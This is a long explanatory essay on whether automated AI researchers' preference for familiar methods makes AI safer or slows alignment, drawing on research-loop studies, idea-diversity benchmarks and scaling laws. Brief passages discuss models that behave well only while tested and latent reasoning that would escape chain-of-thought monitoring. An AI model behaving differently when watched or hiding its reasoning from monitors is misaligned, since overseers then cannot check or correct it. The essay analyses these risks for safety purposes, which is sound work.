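# Would conservative AI researchers make AI safer, or hold back alignment?

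## Automated researchers and the paradigm they inherit

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and they tend to propose ideas close to existing methods. This could help safety, because the next systems would resemble ones that people partly understand. It could also hurt safety if making those systems behave well requires ideas that the automated researchers don't propose.

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human direction. Its successor is the next AI system, which it helps design or train. Its work includes capability research, which makes AI systems more able, whatever their aims, and alignment research, which tries to make them behave as people intend. An agent that does alignment research is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. Oversight is how people, or AI systems they trust, check what an AI system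 does and why.

### One pass of the loop

Anthropic gives its Claude models an exercise that is a small example of the research loop. The agent gets a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and has to make it run as fast as possible. It might start by reading the code and its notes on earlier attempts, then propose a change, such as a different way of storing the numbers that the program multiplies. It then runs the altered program, and a timer gives the score. If the program is faster and still trains the model correctly, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it returns to the last good version and tries something else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports the results in his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April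 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

A laboratory's version of the loop has more steps, and each pass costs far more. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes how researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merge successful changes into the main training run. Failure at any step can hold up the rest. By then OpenAI judged that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents were writing more code, watching more training runs and giving more technical help than in January. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output, and people still set the priorities.

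No single number measures how much of the research this amounts to. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier* and dated 18 November, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarised. In October, agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The estimates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. These success rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to give agents, and OpenAI cautioned that those choices may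 have changed along with the models.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures.

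Conservatism in research is mostly about ideas, so it matters whether AI agents supply them or only carry out the work. OpenAI's interviews with its own staff suggest that agents are starting to supply some. The interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights about pretraining. They also complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop", though one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

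Academic scientists already use AI when deciding what to study. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 of them. When these scientists were looking for a direction, they often asked the model to propose one, but they usually brought their own specific research questions and asked the model to refine or evaluate them. So a model that tends to suggest familiar topics could narrow the choice of topic even when a person writes the final question.

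### What Kuhn saw in tradition

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is, at its core, a concrete achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a community of scientists takes as its model for which problems are worth working on and what a solution looks like. Kuhn considered such examples more fundamental than rules, because scientists learn by working through examples and can share one while disagreeing about the principles behind it. In the broader sense that suits AI, a paradigm is the set of methods, assumptions and example problems that a research field shares. Kuhn used "normal science" to mean work within a paradigm, such as measuring a constant more precisely or extending a theory to a case it should cover.

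Kuhn thought scientific breakthroughs depended on normal science, and had said so in "The Essential Tension" (1959), a talk to a conference on how to identify creative scientists. Much of the discussion there favoured divergent thinking, the readiness to go off in new directions. Kuhn replied that convergent thinking matters just as much. Before Newton, students of light belonged to rival schools, and each writer had to build the subject again from its foundations. Many were original thinkers, but together they made little progress. Once a field agrees on its foundations, its members can spend years on narrow, difficult problems that nobody would attempt without some confidence that the theory will hold. Kuhn argued that only research "firmly rooted in the contemporary scientific tradition" was likely to break that tradition and start another.

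"The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research" (1963) makes the case more bluntly. Kuhn argued that scientific education is dogmatic, that scientists resist novelty, and that both facts help science advance, because someone who knows exactly what an apparatus should do will notice when it does something else. In an example from his 1962 book, Wilhelm Röntgen was carrying out an ordinary study of cathode rays when a screen across the room glowed although it should have stayed dark. He stopped to find out why, and discovered X-rays. But Karl Popper, the philosopher who put criticism at the centre of science, thought Kuhn's normal scientist was badly taught and a danger to science.

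Paradigm conservatism, a researcher's tendency to propose variations on established methods instead of departures from them, is therefore not a defect in itself. In Kuhn's account, science needs both this conservatism and someone who treats a persistent failure as evidence about the theory. The loop in Anthropic's speed exercise looks worse at the second than Röntgen was. It discards a change that scores badly, whether the idea was poor or the failure pointed to something nobody yet understands. An agent could stop and investigate, and a well-designed system might instruct it to, but the score doesn't reward it for doing so.

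### How far out is outside?

The term "new paradigm" in AI often refers to changes of very different sizes. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, sorts them by drawing AI methods as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and the multi-layer perceptron, which stacks artificial neurons in layers, from 1967. Modern deep learning arrived around 2010, and the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, in 2017. Training on human feedback produced chatbots in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer followed in 2024. Any two current chatbots share a recent ancestor, but a chatbot and some other descendant of the perceptron may share only a very distant one.

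Alexander asks anyone who expects a new paradigm which common ancestor the future system would share with present ones. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects a departure from language models that may stay within deep learning. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects deep learning combined with something else. Alexander also argues about how soon such a change might come and when laboratories would find it worth making, but the tree is useful whatever one thinks of the timing.

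An automated researcher that invents a new kind of layer has barely moved on Alexander's tree. If it replaces the transformer but trains the replacement in the usual way, it has gone back to a branch point of 2017. To give up deep learning, it would have to go back to 2010 or earlier. The boundaries are blurred in practice, since engineers can add new layers to a transformer and phase out the old ones until nobody can say when it stopped being a transformer. Writers also differ on what counts as a paradigm shift. Clark describes both the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text, as products of paradigm-shifting ideas, but Alexander's tree has no entry for mixture-of-experts models.

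For safety purposes, it makes sense to define the current paradigm by its training recipe. Developers pretrain large neural networks on broad data by gradient descent (adjusting the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors), then refine them with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Much of what people know about why models behave as they do is knowledge of this recipe, specifically what a network learns from human text and how later training changes it. A successor with a new architecture would still belong to the paradigm if it were trained this way, but not if it skipped broad pretraining or learned by something other than gradient descent.

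Oversight could stop working even if research stays within the current paradigm. Chain-of-thought monitoring checks the reasoning a model writes out in words for signs of bad intentions or errors. Latent reasoning takes place in the model's internal numbers instead, so it leaves no text to monitor. A fairly modest change of architecture could move a model from written to latent reasoning without departing from the paradigm.

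### Relativity or Lego

AI research may not need departures from the existing paradigm. Clark thinks it is mostly like building with Lego, rather than like discovering general relativity. Ideas such as the transformer arrive only now and then. In between, researchers enlarge some part of a working system, such as the data or the computing power, find an engineering fix for whatever breaks, and enlarge it again. Much of the remaining work is repeating known experiments with different settings, which software can choose. In May, it seemed to Clark that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but might not need to in order to automate its own development. He put the chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more.

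The weak point in Clark's argument is the phrase "now and then". Clark himself says the rare ideas dramatically reduced the data and computing power AI needs, so a field that stopped having them would miss out on such gains on every later pass of the loop. He concedes that uncreative systems could still push themselves forward, only more slowly. That is enough for his conclusion about automation, but it leaves open how fast a field limited to Lego-style work would progress.

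Clark's evidence is seven months old, a long time in this field. He cited AI systems that could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Clark's mathematical example was an attempt on about 700 of the problems left by Paul Erdős, which yielded 13 solutions, one of them interesting to the mathematicians involved. In October, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI's staff also credit Codex with pretraining insights. Given these developments, Clark's remark about radical ideas seems to describe AI as it was in spring 2026. The Lego argument still holds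 because it doesn't depend on AI being uncreative.

This kind of step-by-step research depends on being able to tell whether each step worked. Crisp tasks have a clear test of success. Clark's example is designing kernels, the low-level code that runs operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip, where researchers can check whether new code gives the right answer faster. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding which line of research a laboratory should pursue for the next six months, have no such test, and experts may disagree about the result. The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from crisp tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the gain. As The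 Rundown AI points out, the gain may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

Capability and alignment research both include some problems with a clear measure of success and some without. Kernel design is a capability problem with a clear measure. In alignment, Clark describes an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher gave a team of agents a direction to pursue in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. The agents had a score to improve, and they found techniques that beat a human-designed baseline, though at small scale and without success so far on a production model. Conceptual alignment research has no such score, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle its questions and people have to judge the answers by argument. For example, no benchmark can show whether good behaviour under test predicts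 how a system will behave once nobody can switch it off.

In a September post, OpenAI gave alignment as one of its reasons for automating research, since an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI also wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further that weekend and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

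Clark lists several worries about alignment under automation, and conservatism affects two of them differently. The first is that AI systems will come to set the research agenda for their own training, leaving people without good intuitions about how the resulting systems work. Automated researchers that keep to familiar methods make this less likely. The second is that errors will compound as each generation of AI applies an alignment technique to the next. If the technique is 99.9% accurate, the errors are independent and nobody repairs them, accuracy after *n* generations is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. Using familiar methods doesn't reduce this loss unless it helps someone find the errors. The engineers in Clark's scale-up loop can fix what breaks because they can see it break, but they can't see the failure in a model that behaves well only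 while people are testing it.

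## How the research loop favours familiar ideas, and by how much

An automated researcher can favour familiar methods before it runs a single experiment, because it learned what research looks like from published work. The same bias acts again when the agent chooses papers to build on, when changes are kept or discarded based on a score, and when the agent picks its next idea after a failure. The evidence for these steps is uneven, with some covering hundreds of thousands of generated ideas and some coming from one agent that worked on one problem for ten weeks.

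### What the model already knows

The influence of training data is clearest in an agent's choice of tools. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes agents that kept using popular software libraries and datasets even when their instructions named others. After an error, the agent would often attribute the error to the library versions and go back to the ones it remembered from training. A wrong library version is easy to fix, but the same habit is harder to notice in the choice of a research direction, since the familiar choice usually runs without an error.

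Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that training data also leaves out much of what working scientists know from practice, including what failed. Anyone deciding whether a neglected method deserves another try needs to know why people dropped it, and papers rarely record that. Bisht and colleagues have laboratory science in mind, but machine learning probably has the same problem, because most failed training runs never reach a paper.

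After pretraining, developers usually train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can narrow the range of its answers further. Raters tend to prefer answers that the model already considered likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). A model that learns their preferences perfectly will therefore learn to be conventional, and collecting more ratings doesn't help. Narrowing isn't inevitable, though, because ordinary fine-tuning in the same paper's experiments produced some models that were more varied than the text they were meant to imitate. Losing some variety may also do no harm. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are often less diverse than smaller ones, but also that preference-trained models keep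 more diversity among their good answers.

This matters more when the researchers are copies of one model. A thousand copies start from the same knowledge, whereas a thousand human scientists have read different things and had different teachers. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) lists this lack of varied knowledge among the barriers to varied ideas, along with fixation on early ideas. The blog post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* points out that AI researchers could equal any individual human and still do worse than a human group, because the humans think differently from one another. The post then assumes this problem has been solved. Checking proposals one at a time won't reveal the problem because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes, every idea in a pool can score well for novelty while the pool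 as a whole becomes less varied.

### Which papers the agent builds on

Language models tend to cite famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the real ones had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in the same fields. People's reference lists also lean heavily towards highly cited papers, which is how those papers gained their citations, so this comparison exaggerates how much models differ from people.

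Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* by hiding how well known each paper was. They took 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one, and kept the titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from three companies each saw random sets of 30 papers and could cite at most ten. If a model had chosen at random, the tenth of the papers it cited most would have received 15.6% of its citations. The actual share was between 23.3% and 30.2%. The models largely chose the same papers, so mixing models from different companies left more than half of the excess concentration in place.

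Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their pooled choices looked almost random. But one of them did 41 of the 53 sets, so their choices are weak evidence about human taste in general. The experiment shows that the models share a taste, but not that the taste is conservative. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models absorbed a citation consensus or just agree on what a citable paper reads like. The effect on a research loop is similar either way, because agents that build on the same papers will tend to start from the same ideas. Without the limit of ten, the models cited most of what they saw and showed no detectable preference, so the narrowing depends partly on how much an agent has room to read and use.

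### A rule that keeps only improvements

The most detailed record of a conservative loop is *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), from University College Dublin. One agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, using roughly 2,400 hours of processor time, to design an unusual image classifier. Most vision transformers use attention to compare different parts of an image. This one could compare only its own feature channels, such as one that responds to edges and another that responds to colour. Safdar and Saadeldin chose the problem partly because the agent could not fall back on well-known recipes.

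The agent tried one change at a time, recorded it in a research log, and followed the same keep-or-discard rule as in Anthropic's speed exercise. If *s*(*x*) is the score of the current design *x*, the agent keeps a change *h* only if *s*(*x* + *h*) is greater than *s*(*x*). This is greedy hill-climbing. If one change lowers the score by 0.3 points on its own, another lowers it by 0.2, and the two together would raise it by a full point, the agent discards each one and never tries the pair. The rule also gives the agent no way to return to an older design and develop it in another direction.

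On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the agent raised accuracy from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change produced 21.41 of those 26.92 points, or about 80% of the gain, by giving the attention blocks a feedforward layer, which ordinary transformers already have. The later changes were small, familiar refinements, but together they cut the error rate from 8.92% to 3.41%. They removed about three-fifths of the remaining mistakes, which fits Clark's picture of AI research as Lego.

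Those refinements soon became hard to find. In the 29 experiments after the first 13, only six changes helped, by an average of 0.17 points. The agent kept one change that gained 0.01 points, or one image in 10,000, after a single training run. A rule this strict will keep a lucky run near the current best and discard a promising design that starts a little behind.

Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to research papers, let it change the code freely, and rewrote its instructions to encourage new mechanisms. The share of experiments that altered code, and not just settings, rose from 5% to 76% with the same underlying model. The average successful change didn't get any bigger. Because they made all three changes to the setup at once, it is unclear which one caused the increase. But the jump shows how much of an agent's apparent caution can come from what the loop lets it do.

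Many research ideas are never tested quantitatively, so someone has to judge them on paper, and that judgement can also favour familiar ideas. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which AI reviewers gave more weight to technical soundness than to novelty, and sometimes marked innovative work down. Returning to human reviewers would not necessarily fix this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that reviewers struggled to judge novelty before today's AI systems, and treats this as a problem that human and automated reviewers share.

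### After a bold idea fails

The keep-or-discard rule doesn't explain everything the Dublin agent did. After a prominent, ambitious idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several rounds, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It proposed bold ideas again only when people prompted it. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to a small set of well-known papers and seldom used recent or less-cited ones.

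The last phase shows the pattern most clearly. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the agent gained 0.26 points by adopting a form of attention that needs less computation from a published model called Linformer. Its next five ideas were all variations on that block, and all five failed. The agent repeatedly wrote in its log that it should change course, once saying it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and then proposed another variation. Only the sixth idea used a different kind of operation, and a software fault crashed it at the start. The agent fixed the fault and tried again, but the idea failed too, and the researchers ended the programme there.

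Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the conservatism to the workflow, but they attribute the caution after failures and the attachment to familiar papers to the model itself. This is their interpretation of the log from one run of one agent on one problem. They did not have a human researcher do the same task under the same rule, and a person who had to beat the current best every time might well have behaved similarly.

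Other groups have designed systems to counter similar habits. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. A program outside the agent then rejected the result and forced more search, though in one case the longer search still ended with the original baseline. *Iteris* (2026), a system for mathematics research, has a separate exploration agent because the planning agent may keep improving whichever route already looks most natural. The controller in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026) can abandon the current best design and start again from a clean baseline. Greedy search is therefore a choice that a laboratory can reverse, but doing so leaves fewer runs for improving the current best design.

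### 219,655 ideas

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested how narrow agents' ideas are in general by generating 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to graphene. Each run began with the titles and abstracts of five related "seed" papers from 2020 to 2025. Each of five agent frameworks turned these into a proposal. The simplest asked a model for one idea in a single step. The other four, which could also search for more papers, had the model criticise and revise its idea, plan in stages, hold a dialogue between a simulated postdoc and student, or run a tournament between competing hypotheses. All five prompted the model for novel ideas.

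Tang and Yang used a language model to extract the research question and method from every AI idea and human paper. An embedding model then turned each extract into a list of numbers, which you can picture as an arrow. Texts about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

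They defined *exploration breadth* as the average cosine distance over all pairs of ideas in a research area, and *exploration distance* as the cosine distance between one idea and the average direction of its five seed papers.

Breadth and average distance from the seed papers can differ. Suppose three ideas are arrows on a flat page, with A pointing at 0°, B at 60° and C at 90°. The distance from A to B is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5, from A to C is 1 − cos 90° = 1, and from B to C is 1 − cos 30°, or about 0.134. The breadth is the average of the three, about 0.545. If the seed papers point on average at 0°, the ideas lie 0, 0.5 and 1 away from them, which averages 0.5. If the agent instead proposes B three times, the average distance from the seeds is still 0.5, but the breadth drops to zero.

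| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Human papers used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 | Seed papers from the same area |
| Exploration distance | 0.322 | 0.410 | Later papers that cite a seed paper |
| Next year's frontier keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | Later papers that cite a seed paper |
| Estimated citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | Later papers that cite a seed paper |

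AI ideas were about 7.5% less spread out than human papers, and about 21% closer to the seed papers they started from. Mathematics was the only field where AI ideas were more varied than human papers, and that difference was slight and not statistically significant. Both gaps were clear in computer science, the field nearest to AI research. AI ideas differed from their seed papers mostly in method: 90.4% used a method that the seeds did not contain, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question.

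More elaborate agents helped unevenly. The framework with the simulated postdoc and student produced the ideas furthest from the seed papers, at 0.382, close to the human figure. But it also had the lowest breadth of the five, at 0.541. Like the agent that proposed B three times, it moved away from its starting point, but its ideas covered a narrow range.

Four of the five models were small open ones, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and they produced all but 2,400 of the 232,800 runs. The fifth was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Tang and Yang could afford to run only on a sample of seed papers from 2022. Its ideas had the narrowest range of the five, with a breadth of 0.518 against 0.585 for the matching human papers, but they were close to papers that were cited about as often as the human follow-on work. One sample isn't enough to show whether stronger models produce a narrower range of ideas,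 and GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-6 models, but the result gives no reason to expect that scale alone will widen the range.

The human comparisons are imperfect, so the true gaps may be smaller than those in the table. A later paper on a quite different topic can cite a seed paper for a minor reason, such as a statistical method. Such papers increase the human distance without building boldly on the seeds. Ideas that all start from the same five abstracts would also cluster somewhat whoever wrote them, and Tang and Yang did not ask people to write proposals from those abstracts.

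The other two rows are weaker evidence of conservatism. The frontier keywords are the most common tenth of keywords in the following year's papers, so an agent has to anticipate what becomes popular to cover them. It would score badly if it were stuck in the past, but also if it were far ahead of its field. The citation score for an AI idea is the average score of the 20 most similar human papers. When Tang and Yang tried this method on real papers, it predicted citations only weakly (a correlation of 0.155).

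### The same problems, different approaches

Even if agents stay close to the literature, they mostly don't propose what human researchers are about to do next. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with the papers that people published in 2026. A language model broke each proposal and paper into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and another model judged which parts matched.

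Human papers overlap only modestly, so Zhong and colleagues used that overlap as the standard. Agents reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The number of proposals doesn't explain the shortfall, since overlap levelled off well below the human level even when the researchers collected up to 17 times as many.

Agents shared the community's problems and motives far more often than its approaches. In machine learning systems, when nobody assigned Llama 4 Scout a topic, its proposals matched the problem of 7.1% of the human papers but the approach of only 0.8%. Part of this difference arises because an approach is more specific than a problem. Human papers also match one another much less on approach (4.0%) than on problem (28.3%). Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human rates throughout, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell further behind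 them on approaches and plans than on problems.

One example involves mixture-of-experts models, which have to fetch parts of the network, called experts, from slower memory. A 2026 paper retrained the component that selects experts to reuse recent ones. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the network unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. Both are small engineering changes within the current paradigm, but nobody could have predicted one from the other.

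A conservative agent can therefore still be unpredictable, because it can combine known problems and methods in ways that its field does not. In the area of automated research, DeepSeek agents that had assigned topics and could read one another's proposals combined tasks and methods in 3,441 different ways, compared with 2,871 in the human papers. They still covered only about half of the combinations that people used, weighted by how often people used each one.

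Another run of the same agent may be the best predictor of that agent's next idea. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose its own topics in machine learning systems, about 83% of the content of its proposals, as weighted by the benchmark, also appeared in a similar proposal from the same population. The figure for human papers was 15%. Assigning topics greatly reduced the repetition, so it too depends on how people set up the work.

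Eleven reviewers also rated a sample of 192 AI proposals and human papers without being told which were which. They expected the AI proposals to succeed less often, and the gap was widest for proposals that resembled no human paper. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That is plausible, but nobody carried out the proposals, and the reviewers correctly suspected AI authorship for 86% of them. The benchmark also left out the leading laboratories' strongest models. People also have good ideas that models miss, as the title of *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) suggests, and its tests found blind spots that persisted across 66 models.

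### From distance to paradigm

We can't conclude from these measurements that automated researchers will leave the current paradigm unchanged. An abstract that proposed training a language model without gradient descent would break with the paradigm, but it would share most of its vocabulary with ordinary abstracts about training language models. An embedding model might place a proposal to use a standard transformer on whale song much further from those abstracts, even though it would not break with the paradigm.

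Tests of such measures support this. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) added material to a pool of earlier papers and checked whether a given paper's novelty score fell, as it should. The best embedding-based score fell almost every time they added a copy or paraphrase of the paper, but only 66% of the time when they scattered a quarter of its claims across the pool instead. They also collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the earlier paper lowered the score in 25% of these cases. Tang and Yang calculate distances differently, but they also use embeddings as a proxy for ideas.

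Averages are also a poor way to detect rare events. Most human papers are conservative, and Kuhn thought science needed them to be. Suppose that one human paper in a thousand departs from its paradigm, and that its distance from the seed papers is 1.0 instead of the usual 0.41. Removing every such paper would lower the human average by about 0.0006, while the gap Tang and Yang found is 0.088, so nearly all of that gap must come from ordinary papers. Tang and Yang also found that human papers extend to much larger distances than AI ideas do. That finding is more relevant to rare events, though some of those distant papers may only have cited a seed in passing.

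A direct test would compare agents' and people's proposals by which part of the training recipe each would replace, which on Alexander's family tree is how far back the proposal branches off. None of these experiments did this. The Dublin agent could hardly have left the paradigm anyway, because it was instructed to build a kind of transformer and given a training program to work with.

If agents' proposals broke with the paradigm a tenth as often as people's do, but agents wrote a hundred times as many proposals, there would be ten times as many such proposals. But each would still have to score well enough to be kept. The first version of a new method often does worse than a rival that people have spent years improving, and a rule like the one in Dublin would discard the new method after a single run. How a laboratory selects ideas may therefore matter more for paradigm change than how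 far the average idea strays from the literature.

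## What a familiar design gives to forecasting and oversight

A laboratory that keeps only the changes that raise its score will mostly produce larger, better-tuned versions of its current systems. This could help safety, because developers could estimate how capable a new system will be before they train it and could keep using the oversight tools they built for earlier ones.

Nobody seems to have made this whole argument, but several people hold parts of it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data, and thinks that tracking this process is the key to understanding where AI is heading. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees that developers can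 use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. On oversight, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see a unique opportunity in models that think in human language, because people can monitor their chains of thought (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*). In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research may produce results that people struggle to understand, for example because the results use new mathematics.

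The case for conservatism is that if automated researchers stay with known methods, text prediction will stay at the centre of AI and the old forecasts will still apply. People could also follow the results more easily, and the AI systems these researchers build would probably still write out much of their reasoning.

### Forecasting a model before training it

Pachocki and Kaplan both measure progress by pretraining loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To get the loss, you take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", do the same for every other token in the test text, and average the results. A probability of 0.5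 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30, and 1 gives 0.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that this loss falls in a regular way as developers add computing power, data or parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). The podcast CoRecursive uses the result to explain why buying more chips worked so well. A common way to write such a scaling law is

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the amount of computation used in training. *E* is the loss that no amount of computation removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, *A* · *C*^(−*α*), is the reducible loss, and *α* sets how quickly it shrinks.

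Suppose *α* is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains, so a hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss by about 21% in total. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit the three constants of a scaling curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. These constants are specific to the training recipe. If an automated researcher makes a small change to the architecture or the data, the old constants will probably be nearly right, and a few small runs can correct them. If it proposes a system that doesn't learn by gradient descent, the laboratory has no curve to start from and may not know whether the new system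 follows one.

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what matters for safety. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model gives the correct next token a probability of about one half (as a geometric average). But he does not know what those capabilities will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further, saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

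Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

### A bend in the curve

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is a test of how steady progress is when the design stays familiar. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

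The scaling law shows how odd this is. Differentiating the formula gives

d*L*/d*t* = −*α* · *g* · (*L* − *E*)

where *g* is the growth rate of compute, measured as the yearly increase in its logarithm. The reducible loss, *L* − *E*, was smaller in 2026 than before. So for loss to fall seven times as fast, *g* would have to be more than seven times as large. A laboratory that had been multiplying its training compute by 4 every year would have to start multiplying it by more than 4⁷, or about 16,000. More efficient methods would have the same effect as more compute, but that is still an enormous change to explain.

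A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI's earlier progress in pretraining had been unusually slow. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems with a model code-named Spud around March 2026. It could then apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power that was already available. If so, loss may have followed the same curve against compute throughout, even though its curve over time bent sharply. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to settle the question.

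The bend could also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape. But two broader indices of capability, ECI and MCI, don't show the same break. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesised that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, as the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

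Whichever explanation is right, every publicly known model in the record is a large network that OpenAI pretrained on broad data. Progress could still speed up or slow down even if the design stays familiar.

### Ninety hours or 270

The same lesson is easier to see in time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it first estimates how long an expert would need for each task. It then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures, which gives the chance of success at each length, and finds the length where that chance is 50%.

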